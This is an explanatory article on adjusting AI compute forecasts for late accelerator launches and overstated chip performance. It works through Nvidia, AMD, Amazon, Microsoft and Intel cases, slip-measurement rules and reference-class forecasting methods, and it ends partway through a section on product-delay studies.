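# Allowing for Late Chips and Overstated Performance in AI Compute Forecasts

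## What a roadmap promises and what a compute forecast needs

An AI compute forecast is an estimate of how much computing power the world, or one country or company, will have for training and running AI systems at a future date. Nearly all of that power comes from accelerators, chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Forecasters can't count chips that don't exist yet, so they usually start from chipmakers' announcements of which chips are coming, when, and how fast they will be. The announced dates are often too early and the announced speeds too high, and a forecast that copies them repeats both errors.

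A chip roadmap is a manufacturer's public schedule of the products it plans to sell over the next few years. Nvidia, which sells more accelerators than anyone else, published its first roadmap of the current kind in a financial presentation in October 2023. According to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, the data-centre boom had grown so large that buyers needed to see several years ahead to plan. In the same presentation, Nvidia first hinted that it planned to update its AI systems every year.

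Nvidia's current roadmap dates from March 2026, when Jensen Huang, who was then chief executive and has since left the company, showed it at the GTC conference. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) sets it out by year. Blackwell was already on sale, and Rubin follows in 2026. Rubin Ultra, with four pieces of processor silicon in each package and a terabyte of memory, is due in 2027. Feynman, which stacks its silicon in layers, is due in 2028. "Every single year, brand new architecture," Huang said, according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026). This slightly overstates the pace, since Rubin Ultra is an enlarged Rubin; Tom's Hardware counts a new architecture every couple of years and an update every year. The 2027 and 2028 dates still stood in November 2026, according to Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call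 without Jensen Huang* (2026).

An entry on the roadmap gives a name, a year and some specifications, but not the month, the number of chips or which event the year refers to.

### What "release" can mean

A chip passes through at least six stages that somebody, somewhere, will describe as its release.

| Milestone | Reached when |
|---|---|
| Announcement | The maker names the chip in public and gives a date for it |
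| Customer samples | Selected customers receive early units to test |
| Start of production | Factories begin making the version meant for sale |
| First shipment | The first paying customer receives a unit |
| Volume shipment | Deliveries run at a large and regular rate (the forecaster has to fix the threshold) |
| Installed and running | The chips sit in a powered data centre and do their owner's work |

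Rubin shows how far apart these can be. Nvidia sells it mainly inside the Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet-sized computer, or rack, with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. In March 2025 the company promised it for the second half of 2026. In January 2026 Huang said that Vera Rubin was in "full production", but GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* (2026) pointed out that the chips would not come out until the second half of the year. In March Huang repeated the claim, adding that sampling was going very well and that a first rack was already running at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In early June Nvidia put "full production" in the headline of a press release, which GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026) reported with the word "again" at the end of its own headline. Nvidia's release stated at the end that production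 shipments would begin "this fall".

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that component production increased in the spring and that the first revenue shipments of complete racks came in August, somewhat ahead of the June guidance. That was about seven months after Huang first described Rubin as in "full production" in January. His statement may have been true, since a chip spends months in fabrication, packaging and rack assembly before it ships. But a forecaster who took it to mean that chips were already being delivered would have added them to the world's total more than half a year too soon.

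Volume followed quickly. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, as reported by Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Set against the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the results that Nvidia published in November, that is nearly a fifth, and on any sensible threshold it counts as volume shipment. (Nvidia labels this the third quarter of fiscal 2027. Its fiscal years run almost a year ahead of the calendar, which is an easy way to misplace a year of chips.)

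Nvidia met its promised date of the second half of 2026 for both first shipment and volume shipment. Whether it met that date for the last milestone, when a rack starts running, depends on the individual rack. Kerravala reports that the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, took about a month to bring Vera Rubin into production, half as long as the previous generation had needed. A rack that leaves the factory in mid-December therefore starts running in mid-January, so it counts as a 2026 shipment but adds to compute only in 2027. The same wording could hide a much longer delay for another chip. If the first unit shipped on 20 December and large deliveries began in April, the maker could truthfully report that it had met its date, but almost nobody would have the chip in the year they had planned for.

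The milestones don't always come in order, either. That rack at Azure was running in March, and on 21 July Nvidia publicised benchmark results from another system at CoreWeave, a cloud company, weeks before the first revenue shipments. Such machines show that the design works but add almost nothing to the world's compute, so in a forecast "installed and running" has to refer to chips that customers have bought in quantity.

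A date needs to specify a product as well as a milestone. In July 2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber, the new rack designed to hold 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, had been delayed to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia replied that "our roadmap is intact" (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Both statements could be true, since the March roadmap also had Rubin Ultra in the older Oberon rack, and the chip could arrive in 2027 without Kyber.

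### From a date to a quantity

What a forecast needs in the end is an amount of compute by a given date *T*. The basic identity is

$$C(T) = N(T) \times p \times s(T)$$

where *C* is the compute added, *N* the number of chips shipped by that date, *p* the performance of each chip and *s* the share of the shipped chips that owners have installed by then. With several kinds of chip, the forecaster works out the product for each kind and adds them up.

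Comparing the performance of different chips requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) with the same rated performance. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, converts chips into H100e using total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure.

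For the H100 it makes no difference whether one uses the 16-bit or the 8-bit rating, because halving the bits doubles the speed. For Rubin it makes a large difference. Nvidia rates the chip at 4,000 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 17,500 trillion in 8-bit. The first gives a score of 64,000, or about 4 H100e, and the second 140,000, or nearly 9. A forecaster who switches between them halfway through has doubled the answer before any question of delay comes up, let alone the gap between rated and measured speed. Dean compares successive Nvidia chips at 16 bits, and on that basis one Rubin counts as 4 H100e. (In April 2025 Dean had projected 6.)

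On the same page, Nvidia describes a planned Japanese national AI facility with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. At 4 H100e each, these would provide 110,000 H100e once they are all running. If all the chips had shipped by a certain date but the owners had installed only a hypothetical 60% of them, the compute added by then would be 27,500 × 4 × 0.6 = 66,000 H100e.

Different announcements provide evidence about different terms. Specification sheets and keynote performance charts are evidence about *p*. Orders, revenue and factory capacity are evidence about *N*. In March 2026, for instance, Huang said that Nvidia's supply chain could make thousands of Vera Rubin racks a week, a capacity that limits shipments but doesn't guarantee any. News of finished buildings, power connections and working clusters is evidence about *s*. The release date affects *N* and *s* only through timing. A forecaster can use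 it to estimate roughly when deliveries can start, but not how many there will be or how fast they will build up.

A forecaster needs a good deal that the roadmap doesn't provide. Dean splits the growth of the world's compute into better chips, at 1.35 times a year, and more chips, at 1.65 times a year, which multiply to roughly 2.25. The roadmap doesn't cover the larger factor, the growth in the number of chips. Dean gets it from the expected output of two bottlenecks, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one unit, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of it. High-bandwidth memory is stacked memory mounted beside the processor. Dean's table has no separate row for installation.

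The same table shows the difference between flow, the compute shipped in a period, and stock, all the compute in existence at a date. Dean projected a stock of 40 million H100e at the end of 2026 and a flow of 60 million during 2027, which would bring the stock to 100 million by the end of that year. If half of the 2027 flow arrives after the year ends, the flow falls by 50%, to 30 million, but the stock falls by only 30%, to 70 million, because the older chips are still there. Two people can therefore disagree about how much a delay matters simply because one is talking about shipments and the other about the installed total.

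### How to state the uncertainty

Every term of the identity is uncertain, so the forecast should be a distribution of possible values, which is usually summarized with figures such as the median and the mean. The median is the value with half the probability on either side, and the mean is the average weighted by probability. If a forecaster thinks that a new chip will add 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10 million H100e, all equally likely, the median is 3 million and the mean is 4 million. The mean is higher because of the 10 million outcome. The median is the better guide to a typical outcome, but a forecaster totaling expected demand over many sites should add the means, because the medians generally don't sum to the median of the total.

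A 90% interval is a range meant to contain the true value nine times in ten. A forecaster who gives an interval of 1.5 to 6 million H100e, with equal tails, puts a 5% chance on less than 1.5 million and a 5% chance on more than 6 million. About two in twenty of the forecaster's 90% intervals should miss the true value. If they never miss, the intervals are too wide.

Ranges in compute forecasts are better written as factors than as plus or minus a percentage, which is how people tend to write them. For a central estimate of 3 million chips, "within a factor of 2" means dividing and multiplying by 2, which gives 1.5 to 6 million. This range can't go below zero, and it treats half as much and twice as much as errors of equal size. Plus or minus 70% gives 0.9 to 5.1 million, where the low end is less than a third of the centre but the high end is less than double it. Plus or minus 100% reaches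 zero, and anything wider includes negative numbers of chips. Factors also suit the identity, because it is a product. If the chip count is too high by a factor of 2 and the performance by a factor of 1.5, the compute is too high by a factor of 3.

The standard way to make this exact is to assume that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A 90% interval then runs within a factor of

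$$f = e^{1.645\sigma}$$

of the median, and the mean exceeds the median by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. For *f* = 2, σ is about 0.42 and the mean is 9% above the median, which hardly matters. For *f* = 4 the mean is 43% above it, and a forecaster who gives "the expected value" without naming which of the two it is has left out something important. The factor form doesn't suit everything. The installed share can't exceed 1, and delays are easier to handle in months.

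### Who uses the forecasts

AI forecasters use compute to predict when future capabilities will arrive. In Dean's forecast, the stock of compute grows by a factor of 2.25 each year, so shifting the whole curve six months later would divide the stock at any given date by √2.25 = 1.5. The forecast for December 2027 would fall from 100 million H100e to about 67 million, and any capability tied to the original amount would be expected six months later. This is the worst case for a six-month chip delay, because older chips keep selling while the new one is late. Even so, an error of a few months in the chip dates can be as large as many of forecasters' other disagreements.

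Governments use the same figures to decide how much computing capacity to buy and to judge whether export controls work. Dean, for example, projects that China will hold a roughly constant 12% of the world's compute, partly by using chips made there. The totals that depend on Nvidia's roadmap are those of the countries that buy its newest products, so taking the roadmap's dates at face value makes these countries' lead look larger and earlier than it will be.

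The mistake costs energy planners money directly. Dean's forecast has AI data centres needing 29 gigawatts in 2026 and 62 in 2027. If the extra 33 gigawatts arrive evenly through 2027, a six-month delay to all the chips pushes about half of that demand into 2028. Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt site, amortised over 15 years, at about $40 billion "even when you put nothing on it", which is some $220 million for each month the site stands empty. Adding a year to every announced date isn't safe either, because chips that arrive on time, as Rubin did, then have no powered site ready for them.

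## Recording how late past accelerators were

To decide how far to move an announced date, a forecaster needs to know how late earlier accelerators were. No chipmaker publishes a list of its missed dates, and the press covers delays more often than on-time launches, so the forecaster has to build a record from old announcements and earnings statements. The same launch can count as six months late or on time, depending on a few choices about what to record.

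### Rules for measuring slip

Slip is the time between the date a maker first announced for a milestone and the date it reached that milestone. The record should use the same milestone for every chip, as far as possible. For chips that a company sells, first shipment works best. It is less open to interpretation than "full production", and its date can be found because makers usually tell investors when a new product starts to bring in revenue.

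The rule doesn't work for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which design accelerators for their own data centres and rent out time on them. The closest public event is general availability, when any cloud customer can rent the chip, and by then the company may have been using it for months. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates accelerator sales, estimates that Google was making its TPU v5e in meaningful volume several months before the public preview in August 2023. Amazon's wording can also be ambiguous. Early in 2026 it reported that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which, as Epoch AI notes, could mean either delivered or operational.

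Makers rarely promise a day. The record should turn whatever they do say into a window with a start and an end: "second half of 2026" becomes 1 July to 31 December, "late 2025" becomes October to December, and a bare year becomes the whole year. A fiscal quarter goes in with its calendar dates. The actual date often needs the same treatment, since a company may confirm only the quarter. If the promised window runs from *a* to *b* and the actual one from *c* to *d*, the slip lies somewhere between *c* − *b* and *d* − *a*, and the natural central value is the distance between the two midpoints:

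$$\text{slip} = \frac{c+d}{2} - \frac{a+b}{2}$$

When Nvidia introduced the H100 in March 2022, it said that the chip and related systems would be available from the third quarter of that year, a date that CRN's *Nvidia GTC* attributes to an Nvidia manager. On 20 September, Smith (2022) reported in *NVIDIA* that the H100 would miss that quarter and that server makers would ship the first systems in October. Epoch AI also dates the first shipments to October. The promised date could fall anywhere from July to September and the actual date anywhere in October, so the slip is between zero and four months, with a central value of two.

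A chip announced for the "second half" that ships in December is within its window, but has a central slip of two to three months. The record should include both the central slip and whether the chip shipped within its window. The first matters to forecasters who assumed the chip would arrive at the middle of the window, the date used in most models, while the maker will quote the second.

An accelerator's delay is best measured from the first launch date its maker promised publicly. Later dates already include part of the delay, and a maker that revises its schedule every few months will look punctual against its last revision. It also helps to record each revision on its own line, with the day the maker announced it. The revisions show when news of a delay came out and how quickly the promised dates become more accurate as the launch approaches.

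The record includes cancelled products, even though they have no delay in months to enter, because omitting them would leave out the worst outcomes. For example, Intel first promised Falcon Shores, a chip meant to combine a conventional processor with a GPU, in February 2022 for delivery in 2024. In 2023 it moved the date to 2025 and dropped the conventional processor from the design. In January 2025 it decided not to sell Falcon Shores and kept it as an internal test chip.

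Renamed products are harder to track. Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap listed the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as the Vera Rubin NVL144, because the company then counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a Rubin package as a GPU. Anyone who searches the 2026 shipping news for the old name will find nothing and may wrongly record the product as cancelled.

### Eleven accelerators

The table applies these rules to eleven products or product families from five companies. Slips are in months, with the central value first and the possible range in brackets. A minus sign means early. A question mark stands for a date that still needs confirming in the maker's own statements, not one that the maker never gave.

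| Accelerator | First public promise (and when the maker gave it) | Outcome | Slip | Inside the window? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Third quarter of 2022 (March 2022) | First shipped October 2022 | 2 (0 to 4) | No |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 (October 2023) | First shipped late 2024 | 4.5 (−3 to 12) | Yes |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 (June 2024) | First shipped August 2026 | 1.5 (−5 to 8) | Yes |
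| AMD MI325X | Fourth quarter of 2024 (June 2024) | ? | ? | ? |
| AMD MI350 series | 2025 (June 2024) | Volume production June 2025 | −0.5 (−7 to 6) | Yes |
| AMD MI400 series | 2026 (June 2024) | ? | ? | Window ends 31 December 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 (November 2023) | Launched late 2024 | 4.5 (−3 to 12) | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Late 2025 (December 2024) | Generally available December 2025 | 1 (−1 to 3) | Yes |
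| Microsoft Maia 200 | None | In service January 2026 | None | No window |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 2024 (2023) | Launched September 2024; first shipment ? | ? | ? |
| Intel Falcon Shores | 2024 (February 2022) | Cancelled January 2025 | No value | No |

The ranges for Blackwell and Trainium2 are wide because Nvidia and Amazon promised only a calendar year. A launch near the end of 2024 could therefore be anything from three months early to a year late, depending on what the company meant. The central value of 4.5 months comes mostly from the convention of reading "2024" as the middle of 2024. The entries for the H100 and Trainium3 are much better evidence, because their makers named a quarter or something close to it.

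Some chips arrive early. AMD had narrowed its date for the MI350 series to the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that volume production started ahead of schedule. The June start was three and a half months before the middle of that half-year, but volume production comes before first shipment, and a strict record would use the shipping date. A forecaster who assumes that chips are never early will predict too late a date for a chip like this.

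The MI400 series is the least settled entry. Early in 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that engineering samples and low-volume production of AMD's first rack-scale MI455X system would come in the second half of the year, but that manufacturing delays would push the mass-production ramp to the second quarter of 2027. AMD denied any delay and kept to the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Both accounts allow for a first shipment in the promised half-year, since low-volume production would be enough for that. A table comparing the same promises with volume shipments would show AMD at least a quarter late if SemiAnalysis is right.

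Gaudi 3 had a similar problem after its launch. Intel held the launch event within the promised year, but in October 2024 it told investors that the chip would miss its $500 million sales target for that year. A record that included only launch events would count Gaudi 3 as a success.

### Blackwell's missing six months

Blackwell had the most widely reported accelerator delay of 2024, but its entry appears to show none. Nvidia unveiled the chip in March of that year and said partners would offer products based on it later in the year. In May Huang gave investors a much tighter schedule. Production shipments would begin in the second fiscal quarter, which ended in late July, and grow in the third, and customers would have data centres running in the fourth, which ended in January 2025.

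At the start of August, *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia had warned Microsoft and another large cloud company of a delay of at least three months. According to the report, the cause was a design fault that engineers had discovered unusually late. Fortune (2024) and other business outlets covered the story within days. In its reply, Nvidia didn't address the fault but said that customers were receiving samples and that production was on track to ramp up in the second half of the year.

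Later that month Nvidia told investors that it had changed a mask to improve Blackwell's yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. A mask is the stencil used to print one layer of a chip's circuitry, and changing it requires making new wafers, which takes months. SemiAnalysis traced the problem to Blackwell's new packaging, in which small silicon bridges connect the two halves of the processor. The materials expanded by different amounts when heated, which could warp the package. In October 2024 Huang said that the chip had worked but the flaw had made yields low, and that Nvidia was entirely to blame.

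Production shipments of Blackwell began in Nvidia's fourth fiscal quarter, which ended in January 2025. Epoch AI dates the first shipments of the B200, the main version of Blackwell, to late 2024. It records $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for that quarter, about a third of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

Production shipments slipped from the second fiscal quarter in the May schedule to the fourth, a delay of three to nine months with a central estimate of six. Blackwell still arrived within the windows of both earlier promises. The first date was loose enough to absorb a six-month delay, whereas first dates are usually ambitious and later pushed back, so the delay is visible only in a log of the revisions. It still mattered to any cloud company that had timed its new buildings by what Huang said in May.

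A record of first chip shipments does not show problems with the racks that hold the chips. Most Blackwell chips go into the GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. In November 2024, *The Information* reported that these racks were overheating and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the design several times.

### Rubin and the choice of first date

For a while, Rubin's development looked like a repeat of Blackwell's. In late February 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that the first samples had gone out that week and that production shipments would begin in the second half of the year (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*). Rumours of design problems followed. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Squashes Vera Rubin Rumors*, compared them to those that preceded Blackwell, but also reported that the first shipments could come as early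 as July. On 15 July, Huang told reporters in Tokyo that the reports of manufacturing problems were "not true" (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*).

This time the denial proved correct, since the first revenue shipments came in August, the second month of the promised half-year. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, lists CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius as cloud companies with working Vera Rubin racks. Nvidia called the ramp the fastest in its history but, Blackwood notes, gave no unit count.

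In both generations, the first production shipments came roughly six months after customers got their first samples. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and Blackwell's six months included a mask change. Still, the date samples arrive is probably a better guide to the shipping date than any roadmap, because by then the chip exists.

Rubin is also the best example of how much a chip's measured delay depends on which promised date is used. In October 2023, Nvidia's first roadmap of the current kind scheduled a chip labelled X100 for 2025, after Blackwell. Nvidia introduced the name Rubin in June 2024 and gave 2026 as the date. It narrowed that to one half of the year in March 2025, and in June 2026 it said that production shipments would begin in the autumn. As of mid-August 2026, the delay is different for each of these dates.

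| Promise made in | Window | Central slip |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2025 (as X100) | 13.5 months late |
| June 2024 | 2026 | 1.5 months late |
| March 2025 | Second half of 2026 | 1.5 months early |
| June 2026 | September to November 2026 | 2 months early |

It is debatable whether the October 2023 line belongs here. The X in X100 looks like a placeholder for a name that Nvidia wasn't ready to reveal. Rubin is the architecture that followed Blackwell, so X100 would be Rubin, which came more than a year late. But in mid-2025 Nvidia released Blackwell Ultra, an improved Blackwell, which took X100's place on the roadmap. Nvidia could therefore say that it kept to its yearly schedule and only changed the product. A forecaster who had counted on a new architecture in 2025 would still have been wrong, so the safest course is to keep the line and flag the doubt.

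The table also suggests comparing a current promise with past promises that were about as far from delivery. Someone who asks in December 2026 when Feynman will arrive in 2028 is relying on a promise with about two years to run, so the comparable promises for Rubin are in the first two lines. Nvidia made the June 2026 promise two months before delivery, when the factories were already making the parts, so how well it kept that promise has almost no bearing on Feynman.

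### Kyber, and whether to count chips or racks

Nvidia makes complete systems as well as chips, and the two can ship at different times. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Announces DGX H100 ‘AI Infrastructure’ Systems* (2022) gives the third quarter of 2022 for the DGX H100, Nvidia's own H100 server, which is the same quarter as for the chip. By September the company had moved the server to the first quarter of 2023, according to Smith, while other manufacturers' H100 servers were weeks from shipping. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Hopper in Full Production* (2022) reports that more than 50 such models would reach the market by the end of that year. The H100 was therefore two months late if the record counts chips, and six months late if it counts Nvidia's own server, or more if the server missed its revised date.

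Customers who rented H100s waited even longer. In March 2023 Nvidia announced that Oracle was offering them in limited availability, Microsoft had them in private preview and Amazon's service was forthcoming. Nobody had promised cloud access for the third quarter of 2022, so these don't count as slips, but a forecaster who took "available" to mean available in the cloud would have predicted a date more than half a year too early.

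The biggest gap between chip and rack so far concerns Kyber, the Rubin Ultra rack. Its main novelty is how it connects its 144 GPUs. In the version that Nvidia exhibited in March 2026, Lockwood counts 36 thin, upright sleds with four GPUs each. The sleds plug into a large circuit board, the midplane, and the switches that carry data between the GPUs plug into it from behind, so the rack needs no bundles of cable. A detailed account in Chinese by 龙, *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, says that using cables instead would take more than 20,000 copper ones. It describes the midplane as 78 layers thick, made by pressing three 26-layer boards together, with circuit tracks no wider than 25 micrometres.

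On 6 July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia's Kyber rack had been delayed to 2028 because its midplane was still too hard to manufacture. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026) puts the delay at more than 12 months and notes that Huang had demonstrated the rack on stage only three months before. Nvidia had also been working on a substitute made of two older Oberon racks placed back to back. Cloud companies disliked the odd design and the work of running it, and Nvidia scrapped it, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled the version of Rubin Ultra with four processor dies and kept only a version with two, which would roughly halve the performance of each package.

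Nvidia was still denying the delay on 10 July, when *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) covered the dispute. Speaking in Tokyo five days later, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin machines but, as Shilov observed, did not address the reports about Kyber. Huang resigned in November. Kress, by then interim chief executive as well as finance chief, said in Nvidia's release of that month's results that "our roadmap is on track". Like the company's July reply, that statement could still be true if Rubin Ultra ships without Kyber. SemiAnalysis can't be proved right until 2027 is over or Nvidia admits the delay.

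Kyber's entry should therefore stay open, listing the promised date of 2027, the reported date of 2028 and Nvidia's denial of the delay. The size of the reported slip is also uncertain. When Nvidia first showed Kyber in March 2025, it promised it for the second half of 2027. A move from then to an unspecified point in 2028 is a slip of zero to 18 months, with a central value of nine. SemiAnalysis's figure of "more than 12 months" is a stronger claim. It implies a date around the second half of 2028, unless SemiAnalysis was measuring from an earlier internal target that Nvidia never made public.

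If the chip ships on time in the older rack, the number of GPUs in the world may hardly change. Suppliers in Taiwan told Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, that the delay was unlikely to alter the chip roadmap. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to make up for Kyber by selling far more Oberon racks, and in the same July report it put Nvidia's data-centre compute revenue for the second half of the fiscal year 20% above Wall Street's forecasts. Buyers would still lose the ability to make 144 GPUs work as a single machine, along with any performance that the smaller version of the chip lacks. A record for compute forecasts should track the chip and list the rack separately, for cases where a buyer's plans depend on that rack.

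Even this is harder than it sounds, because a product's name can stay the same while the product changes. In March 2025, "Rubin Ultra NVL576" meant one Kyber rack with 144 packages of four pieces of silicon each. A year later it meant a system of several racks, according to the description of the GTC announcements that Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) gave for SemiAnalysis in *Nvidia*. The July reports specify eight Oberon racks connected by optical links. If such a system ships in 2027, a record that matches products by name will show the 2025 promise as kept, even if no Kyber rack has shipped.

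### What the record leaves out

Six rows of the table have both a promised window and a date to compare with it. The maker met the window in five of the six, far better than the industry's reputation suggests. Some of that is real, but much of it depends on which cases are included and how they are counted. Adding Falcon Shores makes it two misses in seven. Also judging Blackwell against the May 2024 schedule, instead of the year alone, makes it three in seven.

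Counting Maia 200 as late would make it four in eight. Microsoft never gave a public date for the chip, so it can't count as late under the rules. In June 2025, however, *The Information* reported that Microsoft had planned to mass-produce it that year and had pushed production into 2026, a delay of at least six months. Companies that build accelerators for themselves have little reason to announce dates early. According to Epoch AI, Google tends to announce a TPU at about the time production starts or later, when most problems that could delay it have either happened or been avoided. A record of public promises therefore mostly covers companies that sell chips and want customers to wait for the next one. Leaked plans can fill part of the gap, but they belong in a separate column because plans that have gone wrong are more likely to leak.

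Press reports of delays can also be wrong, and the record should include the false alarms, because a forecaster who logs only the rumours that came true will overreact to the next one. The 2024 reports about Blackwell were right, but the 2026 rumours about Rubin were wrong, at least about the shipping date. Nvidia's denials do little to help distinguish the two cases, since the company answered in much the same tone both times and both answers were literally compatible with what happened.

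Counting only chips that have already shipped is a subtler error, which makes the average delay look too short. Suppose makers promise ten chips for the second half of 2026, and five ship on time while the other five ship a year late. At the end of 2026, a list of shipped chips will include only the five punctual ones, so the average delay will appear to be zero. The true average is six months, but nobody can calculate it until the end of 2027. This error makes recent years look more punctual than they were, and those years make up much of the evidence because a new product comes out every year.

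The remedy is to select accelerators by the date they were promised rather than the date they launched, and to record the minimum delay so far for any that haven't shipped. For example, if no MI400-series chip has shipped to a customer by 31 March 2027, that row should read "at least three months past the end of the window" until one does. The next section's estimates can use such an entry, whereas a blank row would drop out of the average.

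## Turning past delays into a probability distribution

The simplest way to use a record of past delays is to treat the next chip as a random draw from it. If three launches in ten were a quarter late, the next one has a 30% chance of being a quarter late. Forecasters call this reference class forecasting, and the reference class is the set of past cases. The method deliberately ignores most of what people know about the new chip, because people who rely on such knowledge have a poor record of predicting dates.

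### From the planning fallacy to a table of uplifts

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, named the "planning fallacy", the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when the planner knows that similar projects have overrun. They argued that planners think through the steps of the current project and neglect what happened on comparable ones. Later writers called predicting from a project's own steps the inside view, and predicting from the record of comparable projects the outside view.

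The inside view produces early dates because a schedule can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. If a launch depends on 20 things going right, and each independently has a 97% chance, the chance that all 20 go right is only 54%. An engineer who checks them one at a time will see only a 3% risk in each.

Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a correction. The forecaster picks a reference class, finds the spread of outcomes in it, and makes an intuitive estimate for the new case. The next step is to judge how well such estimates have matched outcomes before, as a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. The forecaster then moves the estimate towards the class average:

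$$\text{corrected} = \text{class average} + \rho \times (\text{intuitive estimate} - \text{class average})$$

Suppose an analyst has studied a chip's design and expects it on time, while past chips were 1.1 quarters late on average. If the analyst's earlier estimates had a correlation (ρ) of 0.4 with the actual delays, the corrected estimate is 1.1 + 0.4 × (0 − 1.1) = 0.66 quarters late, or about two months. An analyst whose estimates had no correlation with the actual delays (ρ = 0) should use the average for past chips. However, very few chip analysts have made enough dated forecasts for anyone to calculate their ρ.

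The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a method for public works. *Procedures for dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) gave the British transport department uplifts for several classes of project, which are percentages that planners add to their estimates. The American Planning Association endorsed the method the following year, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its first use, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Budzier's *Challenges, Causes, Cures* lists three steps: define the class, establish its probability distribution, and compare the new project with that distribution. Planners can also choose how much risk to accept. A planner who wants an 80% chance of finishing by the stated date adds the overrun that 80% of past projects stayed within.

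The UK Treasury publishes simpler uplifts for all kinds of projects. Its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* bases them on the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of large public projects.

| Type of project | Added to duration (lower to upper) | Added to capital cost (lower to upper) |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and development | 10% to 54% | 10% to 200% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2% to 39% | 4% to 51% |
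| Non-standard civil engineering | 3% to 25% | 6% to 66% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1% to 20% | 3% to 44% |
| Standard buildings | 1% to 4% | 2% to 24% |

The "upper" figure is the average overrun that Mott MacDonald found when it compared outcomes with fairly early plans, so plenty of projects did worse. Planners start with this figure and reduce it as they deal with the known causes of overruns. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital is expected to take 28 months to build, and the full 39% uplift raises that to about 39 months. The builders then deal with causes that account for 24% of the usual overrun, for instance by considering only contractors who have built such hospitals before. This lowers the uplift to about 30% and the estimate to 36 months. The Treasury wants clear evidence for each reduction, preferably with independent verification. For a chip, customer samples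 would provide such evidence, unlike a keynote speech.

An accelerator belongs under "equipment and development", which includes manufactured equipment and what the Treasury calls "leading edge projects". With a 54% overrun, a chip announced 24 months ahead would arrive 13 months late. This percentage is hard to apply directly because the overrun depends on which announcement it is measured from, as Rubin shows. Nvidia made its June 2024 promise about 25 months before the middle of the promised year, and the chip shipped 1.5 months after that midpoint, a 6% overrun. If the X100 on Nvidia's October 2023 roadmap was Rubin, the chip was 13.5 months late on a 21-month schedule, a 64% overrun.

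More fundamentally, percentages suit chips badly because a chipmaker can announce a product two years or two months ahead, and the engineering takes as long either way. A building's schedule, by contrast, starts when somebody approves the project. For chips, slips in months or quarters, taken from promises made about equally far from delivery, are a better basis. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* allows this, since it tells planners to use their own organisation's evidence where they have it and generic values only where they don't.

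### How late products usually are

With only six usable accelerators in the record, it is worth knowing how late other technology products tend to be.

Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan (2004), in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?*, sent a questionnaire to 1,252 people, mostly heads of marketing, at computer hardware, software and telecommunications businesses. They asked about the latest product each business had preannounced in the previous two years. Of the 201 people who replied, 113 gave usable answers. Eighty of those 113 products, or 71%, came out after the announced date. They were late by 9.3 weeks on average, with delays ranging from one week to a year. If the other 33 are counted as having no delay, the average for all 113 is 6.6 weeks, about half a quarter.

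The true figures may well be worse. Only 16% of those contacted replied, and marketing chiefs were reporting on their own companies. A product still unreleased at the time of the survey had no final delay to report, so the two-year limit probably excluded some of the longest delays. Wu and colleagues found that early and late repliers gave similar answers on nearly every question, which is weak evidence that the people who never replied would have answered similarly too.

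For comparison, they cite *Truth or Consequences*, a study of software by Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001). Of 123 important programs that companies announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, 47% were more than three months late. Software from that period is only loosely comparable to AI accelerators.

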